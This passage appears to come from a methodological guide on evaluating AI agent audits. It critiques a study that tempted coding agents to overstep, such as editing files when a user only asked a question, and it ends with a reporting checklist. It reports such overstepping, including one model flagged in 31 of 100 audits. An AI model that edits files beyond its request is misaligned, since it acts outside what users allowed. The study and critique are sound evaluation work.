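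*Probing agent overeagerness* used an AI auditor to continue real coding sessions in ways that might tempt a model to overstep. A human then checked each of the three judges on ten transcripts, and the paper weighted the results to represent all the audits (300 or 600) that the judge had scored.

Two of the judges agreed with the human on every case the human could decide. The third judge looked for models that edited files when the user had only asked a question. Its weighted precision was 55%, because the human didn't count edits that affected only comments or documentation. The authors kept these cases as failures, since the written rules covered any edit to a file. The judge flagged Kimi K3 in 31 of 100 audits. If the judge's precision was the same for every model, the human would have counted only about 17 of those. Because the authors published the disagreement, readers can choose between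 the two definitions.

All three recall figures are 100%, but finding no failures in three random unflagged transcripts is compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% among all unflagged transcripts. An interval next to each figure would have helped.

The paper also reports that five filters reduced a public collection of 5,851 sessions to 716, from which 100 were then drawn, with at most four from any code repository. This limit was set because about 31 of 100 randomly drawn sessions would otherwise have come from a single project. The paper gives only the number left after all five filters, so readers can't tell which filter removed the most. The weights correct for which audits the human reviewed, but not for the filters or the repository limit. The results therefore describe how models behave in these constructed situations, not how often coding agents overstep in real use.

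### What a report should state

The following information lets readers work out what a selected set of outputs can show.

| Information to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Treating a search for the worst failures as an estimate of how common failures are |
| Total outputs, including those the selector never scored | Treating a share of one group, such as agents on a message board, as a share of all outputs |
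| Window size and number of outputs reviewed per window | Mistaking growth in traffic for a rise in the failure rate |
| Selector and version, with its search terms or threshold | Mistaking a change in the selector for a change in the system |
| Inclusion probabilities, or a statement that they are unknown | Taking a plain average of outputs that had unequal chances of review |
| Exclusions and missing records, with the number and reason for each | Overlooking failures in runs that crashed, left no log or were discarded |
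| Number of trials, including unpublished versions, prompts and searches | Mistaking the luck of the best result for quality |
| Number of unselected outputs checked, how they were chosen and how many failed | Treating an absence of alerts as an absence of failures |
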